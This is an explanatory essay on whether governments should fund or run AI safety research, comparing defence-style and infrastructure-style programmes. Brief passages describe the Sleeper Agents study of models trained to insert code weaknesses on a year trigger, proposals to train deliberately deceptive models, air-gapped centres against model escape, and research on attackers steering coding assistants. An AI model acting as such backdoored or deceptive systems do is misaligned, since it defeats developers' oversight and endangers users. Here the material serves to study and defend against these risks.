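# Should governments fund or run AI safety research? The defence and infrastructure models compared

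## What a public good is, and how paying for it differs from producing it

Governments pay for national defence and most roads because private buyers would pay for too little of either. People disagree about whether AI safety research, which is work to understand, measure and reduce the chance that AI systems cause serious harm, belongs in the same category. There are four broad views on what governments should do about it. Under the defence model, the state would run a national programme with tax money, direct the research itself and often keep the results secret. Under the infrastructure model, it would build shared facilities and standards for many researchers to use, sometimes for a fee. Others want public grants for independent researchers, who would choose their own problems. Still others think AI companies should bear the cost, with help from private donors, because the companies build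 the systems that create the risk.

AI safety research covers several kinds of work. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, for example by training a coding model to repair a faulty program instead of altering the test it fails. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings, and might look for signals that accompany a false answer. Evaluators test models, and might ask one for help making a dangerous virus and measure how much its answers would help a novice. Security work includes stopping thieves from copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A published alignment method can help every developer, while better security on one company's servers mainly helps that company, so a single economic label is unlikely to fit the whole field.

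### Rivalry and excludability

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. It is excludable if the supplier can keep out people who do not pay. Paul Samuelson built his 1954 theory of public spending on the absence of rivalry, and Richard Musgrave added excludability a few years later. Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods* traces the standard definition, which uses both properties, to a work Musgrave published in 1969. Combining the two properties gives four kinds of good.

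| | Rival | Not rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a sandwich | Club good: a toll road in light traffic |
| **Not excludable** | Common-pool resource: an ocean fishery | Public good: national defence |

A shop can refuse to hand over a sandwich, and only one person can eat it. It is hard to keep boats from fishing in the open ocean, but each fish one boat takes is gone for the others. Defence differs from both because an air force that protects a city protects everyone in it, and a new resident does not reduce anyone else's protection. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren argued in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961) that private firms will not supply defence partly because citizens who did not pay would still benefit.

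In *Public Goods*, his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Julian Reiss observes that toll roads show roads to be excludable, and that congestion can also make them rival. In his view, many commentators class infrastructure with public goods because it benefits people outside the transaction. Defence and infrastructure, the two usual comparisons for AI safety research, are therefore different kinds of good. The operator of a club good, such as an uncongested toll road, can charge for entry and may recover its costs that way. A provider of a public good can't charge for access, so the money has to come from voluntary contributions or compulsion.

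Few goods fit perfectly into one category. James Buchanan, in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, called the textbook definition "highly restrictive". Technology and law can also change whether a good is excludable. Radio broadcasts were once open to anyone with a receiver, but digital technology has made it possible to shut listeners out. Scientific ideas are non-rival by nature, but patents or secrecy can make them excludable for a time.

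### How much to supply

People who buy sandwiches can each choose their own number, and each stops when one more would be worth less than its price. Nobody can choose a personal quantity of national defence. Everyone gets the same amount, so an extra unit benefits everyone at once, and its value to society is the sum of its values to each person. Samuelson's condition follows: supply should grow until the sum of everyone's marginal benefits equals the marginal cost. A marginal benefit is what a person gains from one more unit, and the marginal cost is what that unit costs to produce. For n people and a quantity q,

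MB₁(q) + MB₂(q) + … + MBₙ(q) = MC(q).

Suppose that safety research comes in blocks of $10 million and that five AI companies benefit equally. The first block is worth $6 million to each company, the second $4 million, the third $2 million and the fourth $1 million. The blocks are therefore worth $30 million, $20 million, $10 million and $5 million to the five companies combined. The first three blocks are worth buying, because the combined value of each is at least its cost. But no company acting alone would buy even the first, because it would spend $10 million to gain $6 million. If the public would also gain $5 million from the fourth block, that block would be worth buying too.

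Many projects must be done in full or not at all, so the comparison is between total benefit and total cost. Suppose a research programme costs $100 million and would be worth $30 million to each of five companies, perhaps through fewer failures and lawsuits. Together they would gain $150 million, a surplus of $50 million before counting the benefit to the public. A company that paid for the programme alone would lose $70 million. If all five split the cost equally, each would pay $20 million and have a net gain of $10 million.

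Each company, however, would do better still by letting the others pay. Assume that the companies that agree to fund the programme share the cost equally, and that the results are open to all. If the other four fund it, a company that stays out gains the full $30 million instead of $10 million. If none of the others pays, staying out saves it $70 million. Refusing is therefore the better choice in both cases. All five can reason this way, so the programme does not happen, although each would have preferred it to happen on equal shares. Free riding is the economic term for benefiting from what others pay for without paying oneself.

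Five companies are few enough to negotiate, and they might sign a contract under which nobody pays unless everybody does. Each would then choose between gaining $10 million and gaining nothing. The threat to cancel is the contract's weak point, because if one company refuses to pay, the other four can still go ahead at $25 million apiece and gain $5 million each, and the company that refused knows this. With only three payers, the share rises to about $33 million, which is more than the programme is worth to any of them, so the deal fails. The companies may end up with four payers and one free rider, or with a long delay while each tries to be the one left out.

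This problem gets much worse as more people are involved. Musgrave explained why in a 1939 footnote, which Desmarais-Tremblay regards as the first clear statement of the free-riding argument in English. When many people share the cost of a service, one person who pays less hardly changes the supply, and so gains without provoking the others. Five companies could perhaps hold each other to a contract, but the millions of people who would also benefit from safer AI cannot. Their share of the benefit is the part that private bargaining is most likely to leave out.

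People free ride less than this theory predicts. Reiss describes a common experiment in which each participant receives some money and secretly decides how much to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. With ten players who hold €10 each, everyone ends with €20 if all give everything, but a player who gives nothing while the rest give everything ends with €28. Purely self-interested players would give nothing, yet total contributions usually come to between 40% and 60% of the best possible level. Contributions fall as the game is repeated and rise when players can talk face to face. These results come mostly from students playing for small sums, and a company that answers to shareholders may behave more as the theory predicts. Even so, voluntary funding is more likely to be too small than to be absent.

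The result changes if one beneficiary is large enough. Suppose that one of the five companies would gain $110 million from the same programme and the others still $30 million each. The large company would come out $10 million ahead even if it paid the whole bill, so it pays, and the other four benefit without paying. The economist Mancur Olson called such a group "privileged". Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply the idea to states in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, suggesting that some may have reason to supply AI safety for their own sake whatever other countries do. They also expect companies in general to underinvest, because a company bears the full cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit.

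A privileged group gets some of the good, but not necessarily enough. Suppose the programme could cover more kinds of failure for another $20 million, and that this would be worth $10 million to the large company and $5 million to each of the other four. The extension would be worth $30 million in total, but the large company would lose $10 million by paying for it alone, so it would stop at the original programme. The fact that one rich company already pays for safety research is therefore weak evidence that the world has enough of it.

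### Externalities and spillovers

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. A refinery that fills the air with smoke imposes a cost on its neighbours, while a beekeeper whose bees pollinate a nearby orchard benefits the orchard's owner. Every public good creates external benefits, as Reiss notes, but not everything that creates external benefits is a public good, since honey and orchards are both private goods.

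Many economists use "spillover" to mean externality. In discussions of research it means, more narrowly, the part of a result's value that goes to people who did not pay for it. In the example of the large company, the original programme is worth $230 million to the five companies. The company that pays for it gets $110 million of that, and the spillover is the other $120 million plus whatever the public gains.

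Private parties can sometimes capture these outside benefits. Ostrom and colleagues give the example of a builder whose supermarket would bring customers to a nearby drugstore. If the builder also owns the land next door, he can collect the gain as higher rent. Where no such arrangement is possible, they see bringing the outside costs and benefits into the decision as a function of government.

AI companies can create both external costs and external benefits. A company that releases a poorly tested model resembles the refinery, since other people will bear part of any damage, while one that publishes a method for finding dangerous behaviour resembles the beekeeper. The usual remedy for an external cost is to charge the party that causes it or forbid the conduct, and the usual remedy for an external benefit is to pay for more of it. Much of the disagreement over who should fund safety research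 arises because some people see it as cleaning up after a company's own product and want the company to pay, while others see it as new knowledge for everyone and want taxpayers to pay.

### Paying for a good and producing it

Free riding gives a government a reason to act, because it can use taxes to make every beneficiary contribute. It must still decide how much research to buy. Samuelson's condition depends on what each person would gain, which a government cannot observe directly. If it taxes people according to the benefits they report, they have reason to report too little. Economists have designed bidding schemes in which people do best by reporting truthfully, but Reiss points out that the best known of these requires very large payments.

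Free riding does not show who should do the work. Buchanan, in *Which Goods Should Be Public*, claimed only that the theory of public goods "should surely be of some assistance" in deciding what government ought to supply. One reason for caution is that supplying a public good involves two separate jobs. Provision is deciding that a good will be supplied and paying for it, and production is doing the work. For example, governments provide air defence using fighter aircraft that companies build.

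Ostrom and colleagues drew this distinction between paying for a public good and producing it in 1961, in an essay on the many overlapping local governments of American cities. Their example was mosquito control. Everyone in a district benefits from having no mosquitoes and no resident can opt out, so a public agency has to pay. But the spray and equipment are ordinary goods, and a private firm can do the spraying under contract. The US Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations used rubbish collection to make the same point in *The Organization of Local Public Economies* (1987). A town that chooses collection twice a week has made a decision about provision, and it can then either collect the rubbish with its own lorries or hire someone else to do it.

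A government can pay for even policing without producing it. After Lakewood, California, incorporated in 1954, Los Angeles County began selling services to new cities on a much larger scale. For a set price, a city could buy a police car on continuous patrol, with supporting services. Residents received the protection as a public good, while their council bought it much as it might have bought road repairs. In a 1977 essay, Vincent and Elinor Ostrom listed several options for local services, including vouchers, purchases from another government, and standards that leave each household to hire its own supplier.

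The main options for AI safety research can be roughly ordered by how much of the work the state does, from most of it to very little.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who does the research | Who chooses the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-run laboratory | Taxpayers | Government employees | The state |
| Contract | Taxpayers | A company, university or non-profit | The state, through the contract |
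| Grant | Taxpayers | Researchers outside government | Mostly the researchers, though the funder picks among proposals |
| Shared facility | Taxpayers, sometimes with fees from users | The users | Mostly the users |
| Rule or tax | AI companies | Under a rule, the companies or testers they hire; under a tax, whoever receives the revenue | Under a rule, the state sets the requirement; under a tax, it depends on how the state spends the money |

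Real institutions often mix these arrangements. A contractor-operated laboratory, which the government owns and funds but a university or company manages, falls between the top two rows. A rule also splits provision itself, since the state decides that the work will happen and the companies pay for it. The choice of arrangement also affects who sees the results. A state laboratory can publish its findings or keep them secret, and so can a company testing its own model under a rule, unless the rule requires disclosure.

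How far a government can safely pay others to do work instead of doing it itself depends partly on whether it can judge the quality of that work. Ostrom and colleagues argued that a public agency can hold an outside producer to account when it has a measurable standard, such as the quantity of pollutants in air samples. They thought policing was much harder to judge, because a count of arrests means little without knowledge of local conditions. Much AI safety research is also hard to judge. An official can count the tests a contractor ran on a model, but if the tests found nothing wrong, the official still needs some way to tell whether the model is safe or the tests were poor.

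## The case for running AI safety research as a defence programme

Defence ministries often buy things whose quality is hard to judge. A new missile may have to work in a kind of war that nobody has fought yet, and there are hardly any other customers to learn from. Besides paying, governments therefore set the requirements, monitor the work, run the trials and decide who may see the results. Supporters of the defence model think AI safety research needs similar control.

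### How a state supplies defence

Taxes pay for defence, so residents cannot decline to contribute. The armed forces decide what they need, such as an aircraft with a certain range and payload, and the legislature approves the money. Companies compete for the contract, and officials monitor the winner's progress, test what it builds and order changes. Private firms do much of the production, but the state decides in detail what they produce.

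The state has this control largely because it is the only domestic buyer, a position economists call monopsony. A company that designs a fighter jet cannot sell it to the public and needs its government's permission to sell it abroad. Because a new weapon has no market price, governments often repay a contractor's expenses and add a fee. This makes companies willing to take on development work that might fail, but it also gives them less reason to keep costs down.

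Governments can also compel suppliers. Under the US Defense Production Act, the president can make companies accept contracts that are "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense", as Hastings-Woodhouse explains in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). The president can also control how suppliers distribute essential materials, services and facilities. She suggests that a government might use these powers to claim the computing capacity AI companies need for their largest training runs. The companies would stay in private hands but could no longer build frontier models on their own. It is uncertain whether this would work, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

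Finally, the state can classify defence work, which limits access to people who have a security clearance and a need to know. This keeps designs and weaknesses from an enemy, but also from most of the scientists who might notice a mistake.

### Why AI safety might belong with defence

The argument begins with the size of the possible harm. If someone used an AI model to make a dangerous virus, it could also infect people who had never used AI. Research that makes such an attack less likely is therefore a public good, like defence. An AI company might be unable to pay for the harm afterwards, since the damages could exceed everything it owns.

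Some of the danger comes from other governments. A foreign intelligence service might steal a model's weights and remove its safeguards. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by RAND, a research organisation, that companies may be unable to prevent such a theft without government help. Security agencies already counter foreign spies, and they also have relevant skills. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), VandeHei calls the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American code-breaking agency, the only federal body with the staff and expertise to probe the strongest models for dangerous abilities. That is a slight overstatement, because the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the US center, has also tested frontier models.

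Another argument for the defence model is speed. AI companies release new models every few months, while a new regulation can take years. A programme with its own staff, budget and legal powers could start work on a new danger without waiting for commercial demand or a new regulation.

A government could also fund experiments that companies would postpone or never run because they are unprofitable. Suppose that training a certain model would cost $2 billion today, that the cost halves every year, and that a company could profit from the model only if training cost $250 million or less. The company would wait three years. A government that paid the full price now would have those three years to learn what such a model can do and prepare for it. Other experiments might never be profitable. For example, a company that trained a model to deceive its operators, in order to see whether existing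 tests catch it, would risk an accident and have nothing to sell.

These points do not all support the same policy. Safety research benefits many people, which is a reason to fund it through taxes, but taxes can also pay for grants and shared facilities. The case for state direction rests on the need for speed and for experiments that no customer would pay for, while the case for secrecy rests on results that would help an attacker. If researchers would improve an interpretability method faster when all of them could read it, there is a case for funding it publicly but little reason to include it in a secret programme.

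### Hammond's Manhattan Project for AI safety

Samuel Hammond turned this argument into a plan in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable public model, two months earlier, and Hammond thought the normal channels of government were too slow for what would follow. The project was named after the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, but officials from the Department of Energy or another civilian agency would oversee it. It would have five functions.

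The first was coordination, which would require the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a public-private venture, disclose their plans in confidence and agree on shared safety rules. Companies now disclose some of this by choice. As Defense One reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to qualify. The order rules out compulsory licensing, although VandeHei reports that the administration has in practice rejected or pulled back several models.

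Hammond's second function was to build air-gapped government data centres, which have no connection to outside networks, so that a dangerous model could not escape onto the internet. The third was to compel the companies to work together on safety research and to train and test their riskiest models inside those centres. Neither has happened in that form. The 2026 scheme instead gives officials access to models that companies have trained for themselves.

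Fourth, academics and other outside scientists would get testbeds to study the internal workings of large models. Few researchers had unrestricted access to such models, and fewer still had the computing power to examine them. To show how much work remained, Hammond cited an experiment in which OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain what each neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model, responded to. The explanations accounted for at least 80% of a neuron's behaviour for only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons. Providing testbeds is closer to infrastructure than to defence, and part of this function already exists. In 2024 the National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time.

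The fifth function was for the government to train its own models, to protect sensitive data and reduce its dependence on companies. The government has instead relied heavily on company models. By August 2026, according to Defense One, federal customers could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the NSA was experimenting with Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. Parts of the NSA had also lost access to a version of Mythos for a time. Hammond was concerned about this kind of dependence on a supplier, but the loss of access came from a dispute over the administration's own export controls.

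Hammond also sorted AI research into three tiers, much as biologists sort laboratories by the danger of what they handle.

| Tier | Work in the tier | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Uses and extensions of existing large models | Companies carry on as before |
| Orange | Models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4 | Companies disclose their plans in confidence, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep the weights private |
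| Red | The largest and riskiest training runs | Companies work only in secure government data centres, under official oversight |

Hammond suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a rough guide to its tier. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI similarly required companies to notify the government before training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results, much as in the Orange tier. But Hastings-Woodhouse points out that companies never had to run any particular test, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Companies have since trained models far beyond GPT-4, so today's leading models would all have begun in Orange or Red under Hammond's original boundaries.

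Hammond also wanted the project to deliberately train some models to behave badly, which he considered too risky for a private company. Companies have done some of this anyway. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. A company worried about its own future models can evidently have reason to run such an experiment even if nobody will buy the result, at least while the experiment is small.

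Hammond compared the Manhattan Project's cost, $24 billion in 2023 prices, with the highest estimate for training GPT-4, $200 million. The bomb programme's budget would have paid for 120 such training runs, and he thought several billion dollars would let the government train models well beyond the companies' reach. That advantage may not have lasted. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, expected that training a single model might cost $100 billion by 2027, about four times Hammond's figure for the entire Manhattan Project. They also put the Manhattan Project's cost at about 0.4% of national income a year, equivalent to roughly $100 billion a year now. A government might need a budget of that size to stay ahead of the companies, though it could spend far less if it only wanted to test their models.

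### Apollo as an alternative, and rules for a single project

Chessen, a RAND fellow, and Martell, the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, would rather copy Apollo, the civilian Moon-landing programme. Their programme would be open and would spread AI through the economy, with help for small businesses, public education and new energy supplies. It would also fund safety and security research, as well as technical approaches that companies neglect. Its goal is American leadership in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, and safety research is only one of its seven parts. It is still useful to compare with Hammond's plan because it would be national in scale without military secrecy.

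Chessen and Martell base much of their case on public trust. By their count, nuclear power has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, yet many Americans distrust it because they associate it with weapons and fear radiation. Chessen and Martell expect a secret, militarised AI programme to arouse similar suspicion. The comparison is suggestive, but distrust was probably not the only reason nuclear power grew slowly, since plants were also expensive to build.

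Hastings-Woodhouse asks how the government should organise AGI development if it brought it into one project, but takes no position on whether it should do so. In her proposal, the project's leaders would keep measuring how hard it is to control systems more intelligent than people, stay willing to abandon rapid development if the evidence was bad, and plan from the start for what would follow success. A board of technical experts would have legal power to block new training runs, and either the leadership or the technical staff could call an emergency pause. The people who estimated the risks would work separately from those who managed them.

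She also wants staff to have a protected channel for dissent, one that must resolve their concerns as well as record them. For urgent warnings, her model is CRITIC, an American intelligence system that began in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. These internal checks matter especially in a single secret project, which would have no rival company or outside researcher to catch a mistake.

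### The risk of starting a race

A government might set out to make AI safe and end up trying to build it first. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A few months later Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). His department has since posted that AI is the next Manhattan Project and that "THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN" (quoted in Angry Planet, *Which Way to Armageddon?*). None of these statements describes a safety programme, which suggests that if Congress funded a Manhattan Project for AI, it might not be the one Hammond proposed.

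Hammond's own plan carries some of the same risk, since he wanted the government to build models "far more powerful than what is currently economical by private actors". He argued that AGI was coming anyway and that it was better to meet a dangerous system first in a sealed facility. If alignment proved very hard, he argued, the project would supply solid evidence for shutting AI development down. Chessen and Martell think the Manhattan label could provoke a militarised race with China, which the United States might lose because China builds power stations and other large infrastructure quickly.

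The weakest part of the reply is Hammond's assumption that officials who found a dangerous result would act on it. People whose budget depends on beating a rival have a reason to continue the work, whatever the rules for a pause. A programme that tested companies' models and trained no frontier models of its own would mostly avoid this problem, but it would also give up most of the early warning that Hammond valued.

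Gibbons wants to give the government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and she argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She examines analogies about who commands the technology, what safety means, and the Manhattan Project. A nuclear weapon does its damage when a leader orders its use, whereas most harm from AI comes later, when other people misuse a model that a company has released. She cites two experts who find no nuclear equivalent to such a release. A secret laboratory might discover that a model is dangerous, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. According to Defense One, the June 2026 testing scheme does not cover models whose weights anyone can download.

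The historian Adam Tooze complains more broadly in *Against historic normalization* (2026) that people tend to choose historical comparisons with comforting endings. The nuclear arms race did not end in nuclear war, but this does not show that an AI race would end safely.

### Secrecy and the cryptography request

Secrecy limits who can use safety research. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told the US center, then called CAISI, to stop publishing its tests of frontier models. Budd praised the NSA's expertise but argued that open results help later researchers (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The center had published security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, which helped businesses decide whether to use them. National controls can also shut out researchers from friendly countries. Export controls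 on Mythos cut off the UK government's AI testing institute for a time, as Straight Arrow News reported in *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

Defenders of secrecy reply that some findings would help attackers more than anyone else, and that a government can often publish the remedy without the method. Something similar happened in December 2026 with cryptography, the mathematics that protects online banking and private messages. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the government and would not publish their methods. Three days earlier, the NSA had urged a rapid move to newer encryption standards that the weaknesses do not affect. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) recounts that Matthew Prince,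 who runs the internet company Cloudflare, told the public he knew of something serious but could not yet give all the details. People could protect themselves by following the NSA's advice, but outside cryptographers could not check the findings or look for related flaws.

The NSA may also have asked the companies to pause their cryptography research. A Reuters report, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The NSA was reportedly also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give it a first look at important discoveries. VandeHei also reported a request for a pause, but did not know whether every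 company had complied. The NSA pushed back on the reports on 8 December, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026), so whether it requested a pause is in dispute.

If the reports are right, a security agency persuaded three rivals to stop a line of research without any new law. That is a striking example of the coordination the defence model promises, but much weaker evidence that the state could do the research itself, because company researchers found the weaknesses. Cryptography is also unusual because governments have long had a strong interest in it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called encryption something of a special case when he said the government was right to make such decisions.

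Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies could do the same work. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. One source told Reuters that the pause had cost Anthropic nearly two months and that, by some estimates, Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. The two figures are not quite comparable, since the pause covered only cryptography and the estimates concern AI models in general.

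The NSA has a conflict of interest as well. It protects American systems but also gathers intelligence by breaking other people's codes, so it can benefit from a weakness that stays secret. Wheatley's *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (2026) reports Soghoian's complaint that outsiders never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". In this case the agency did publicly urge people to adopt stronger encryption, but outsiders can't tell how long it waited or whether it has kept other weaknesses to itself. A defence agency that ran AI safety research would also be tempted to keep a model's flaw secret whenever the flaw was useful for spying.

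### Power and the military customer

Chessen and Martell object that a secret central programme would put too much power in a few hands, but AI companies already have this problem. Gibbons compares the head of an AI company, who can personally decide to release a dangerous model, to an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. Some members of Congress want to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first. Moving AI safety research into government would replace several private decision-makers with one public authority that has to answer to voters and courts.

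Secrecy weakens that answer, because voters cannot judge work they do not know about. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, atomic scientists raised concerns during the Second World War, and wartime secrecy suppressed their dissent. The board and the dissent channel that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would help only if Congress gave them legal force and their members could see the classified work.

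A military customer may also want fewer limits on the technology than its makers do. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. When Anthropic refused to loosen certain safeguards, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, according to Defense One. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the military was using more of Anthropic's tools even as it argued in court that they threatened national security.

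Anthropic sued over the government's action, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of it, according to Defense One. But in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

The dispute is good evidence that a military customer may punish a supplier for insisting on limits, but it doesn't show that the armed forces would do poor safety research, since the two sides were arguing about how to use a finished model. The NSA was using Mythos partly to test the defences of American military networks, which is a kind of security research. Hammond's choice of a civilian agency would also keep the Pentagon from being the programme's direct customer. But Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it had many other customers. A contractor that did safety research only for the military would have found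 it much harder to refuse.

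## The case for supplying AI safety tools as infrastructure

Under the infrastructure model, the state pays for expensive tools that many AI safety researchers need, and the researchers decide what to do with them, much as a government builds roads without telling people where to drive. The researchers would mostly work for universities, non-profits and companies instead of one military customer, and could usually publish what they found.

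### What roads, power grids and measurement standards have in common

A bridge costs about the same to build whether one thousand or ten thousand cars will cross it each day, and until traffic gets heavy, one more car adds almost no cost. A power grid also requires a large investment before it can serve its first customer. Measurement standards are a purer case, because one laboratory's use never limits another's. Scientists worked for decades to define the kilogram by a constant of nature, and any laboratory can now use that definition.

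Defence has high fixed costs too, but unlike a toll road or a metered power grid, it protects people whether or not they pay, and it does not become congested as more people are protected. People also put roads and grids to uses that the builders never planned. For example, engineers wired cities for electric light, and the grids later powered computers.

In *Infrastructure: The Social Value of Shared Resources* (2012), the legal scholar Brett Frischmann defines infrastructure by its role as a shared input. Many people can share it, up to some level of use, and they want it mainly to produce other things, which can be almost anything, including public goods. Frischmann argues that market prices therefore understate its value. For example, a delivery company will pay for a road out of what it earns from deliveries, but a volunteer who drives to a flooded village can't bill everyone who benefits.

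Suppose a company would pay $2 million to use a large computer for a month to improve a product. A university team with a $200,000 grant could use the same month to develop a test for deceptive behaviour worth $10 million to AI developers and the public. The computer's owner will rent it to the company, which can pay more. Frischmann generally favours opening infrastructure to everyone on equal terms, because officials are bad at predicting which uses will matter. That works for an uncrowded road, but only one of these two users can have the computer that month, so someone has to choose between them.

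### Five shared tools for safety research

Among AI safety tools, computing power is the most like a road. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that an owner can easily deny people access to physical chips, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Officials can therefore direct computing time to safety work. A public facility would take proposals, have experts rank them and give each winner a set number of computing hours.

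Secured access to frontier models would help outsiders do research that they can't do through an ordinary chatbot account. A company would keep its model's weights on guarded servers, and approved researchers would submit experiments and receive measurements but never the weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University, already does something similar for models whose developers have published the weights. Antypas (2025), in *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, describes it as a way for scientists to probe and alter the insides of models with trillions of parameters. Many researchers can share one loaded copy of a model, so they don't each have to rent dozens of chips.

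A shared test suite would let evaluators test different developers' models on the same questions under the same conditions. Writing the suite is expensive because experts must devise the tasks and check the answers, but running it again costs little. If the questions reach the internet, they may end up in a model's training data, and a high score then shows only that the model was trained on them. The operator would therefore have to keep some questions private and replace them regularly.

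An incident database would collect reports of failures so that companies could learn from each other's accidents. Aviation has had one since 1976. Pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which cannot punish them, and NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill for a voluntary federal programme to track AI flaws, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A voluntary scheme is weak because companies with embarrassing failures have the most reason not to report them.

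Technical standards would make test results comparable by specifying details such as how many attempts a model gets at a task and which tools it may use. Without such standards, two laboratories can test the same model and report very different scores.

| Tool | What limits the number of users | Can the operator exclude people who don't pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Each chip can do only so much work | Easily |
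| Secured model access | Chips, and staff to vet researchers | Easily |
| Shared tests | Exposure, which spoils the questions | Only while the questions stay private |
| Incident database | Almost nothing | Yes, but exclusion would defeat the purpose |
| Technical standards | Almost nothing | Partly, by selling the documents |

### The National AI Research Resource

The main American attempt at this kind of infrastructure is the National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) has run as a pilot since January 2024. It offers computing time, data, models and training. Obernolte, the Republican congressman who sponsors the bill to make it permanent, told colleagues that advanced AI research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies.

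The NAIRR Task Force's original plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of that, $2.25 billion would pay for computers, data and other resources in three rounds of $750 million, two years apart, so that new equipment would arrive as the old aged. The organisation running the NAIRR would need another $55 million to $65 million a year.

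The pilot was much smaller and relied on existing machines. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated its initial capacity as equivalent to about 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, when Meta and Microsoft had each reportedly bought more than 150,000. One supercomputer, Summit, supplied 87.5% of that capacity and was due to retire that October. The machines were also used for other work, and the computing time set aside for AI projects would have been enough to train a model like GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4. Many projects had to share that time.

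Companies donated much of the rest. NSF lists $30 million in support from Nvidia and $20 million in computing credits from Microsoft. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and social effects. Anthropic, which calls itself a safety-focused company, offered ten climate change researchers access to Claude.

Demand has been strong. Antypas reported that by April 2025 the pilot had received more than 600 requests and had 350 approved projects under way. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators by September 2026. That month NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a permanent NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The Operations Center's staff will train users, coordinate the agencies and companies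 that supply the computers, and run the website where researchers apply.

The award is $7 million a year, little more than a tenth of what the Task Force thought operations would cost. According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of the call for proposals, it doesn't cover direct research or the purchase of infrastructure. NSF is paying for infrastructure separately. It has announced $100 million for state and regional computing hubs and $83 million for shared data systems, and a $457 million computing facility in Texas should open in the 2027 fiscal year. All of these serve science in general.

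It is hard to establish how much of NAIRR serves safety research. The NAIRR Pilot's first call for projects emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", but the first winners also included teams mapping permafrost and identifying farm pests, as the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2024) reported. The current goals put discovery and innovation first and interpretability, security and trust last. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* showcases five projects, two of which serve safety research. One tested whether an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code, and the other was the Deep Inference Fabric. The remaining three concerned crop pests, cervical cancer and untying knots. The safety share of the whole programme is probably lower than two in five, since NSF chose these projects for publicity.

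The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* gives an older, lower figure. It sampled grants from NSF's computing directorate between 2018 and 2022 and estimated that 10% to 15% of the directorate's annual AI funding went to trustworthy AI. That category included fairness and privacy, so safety research in the narrower sense received less.

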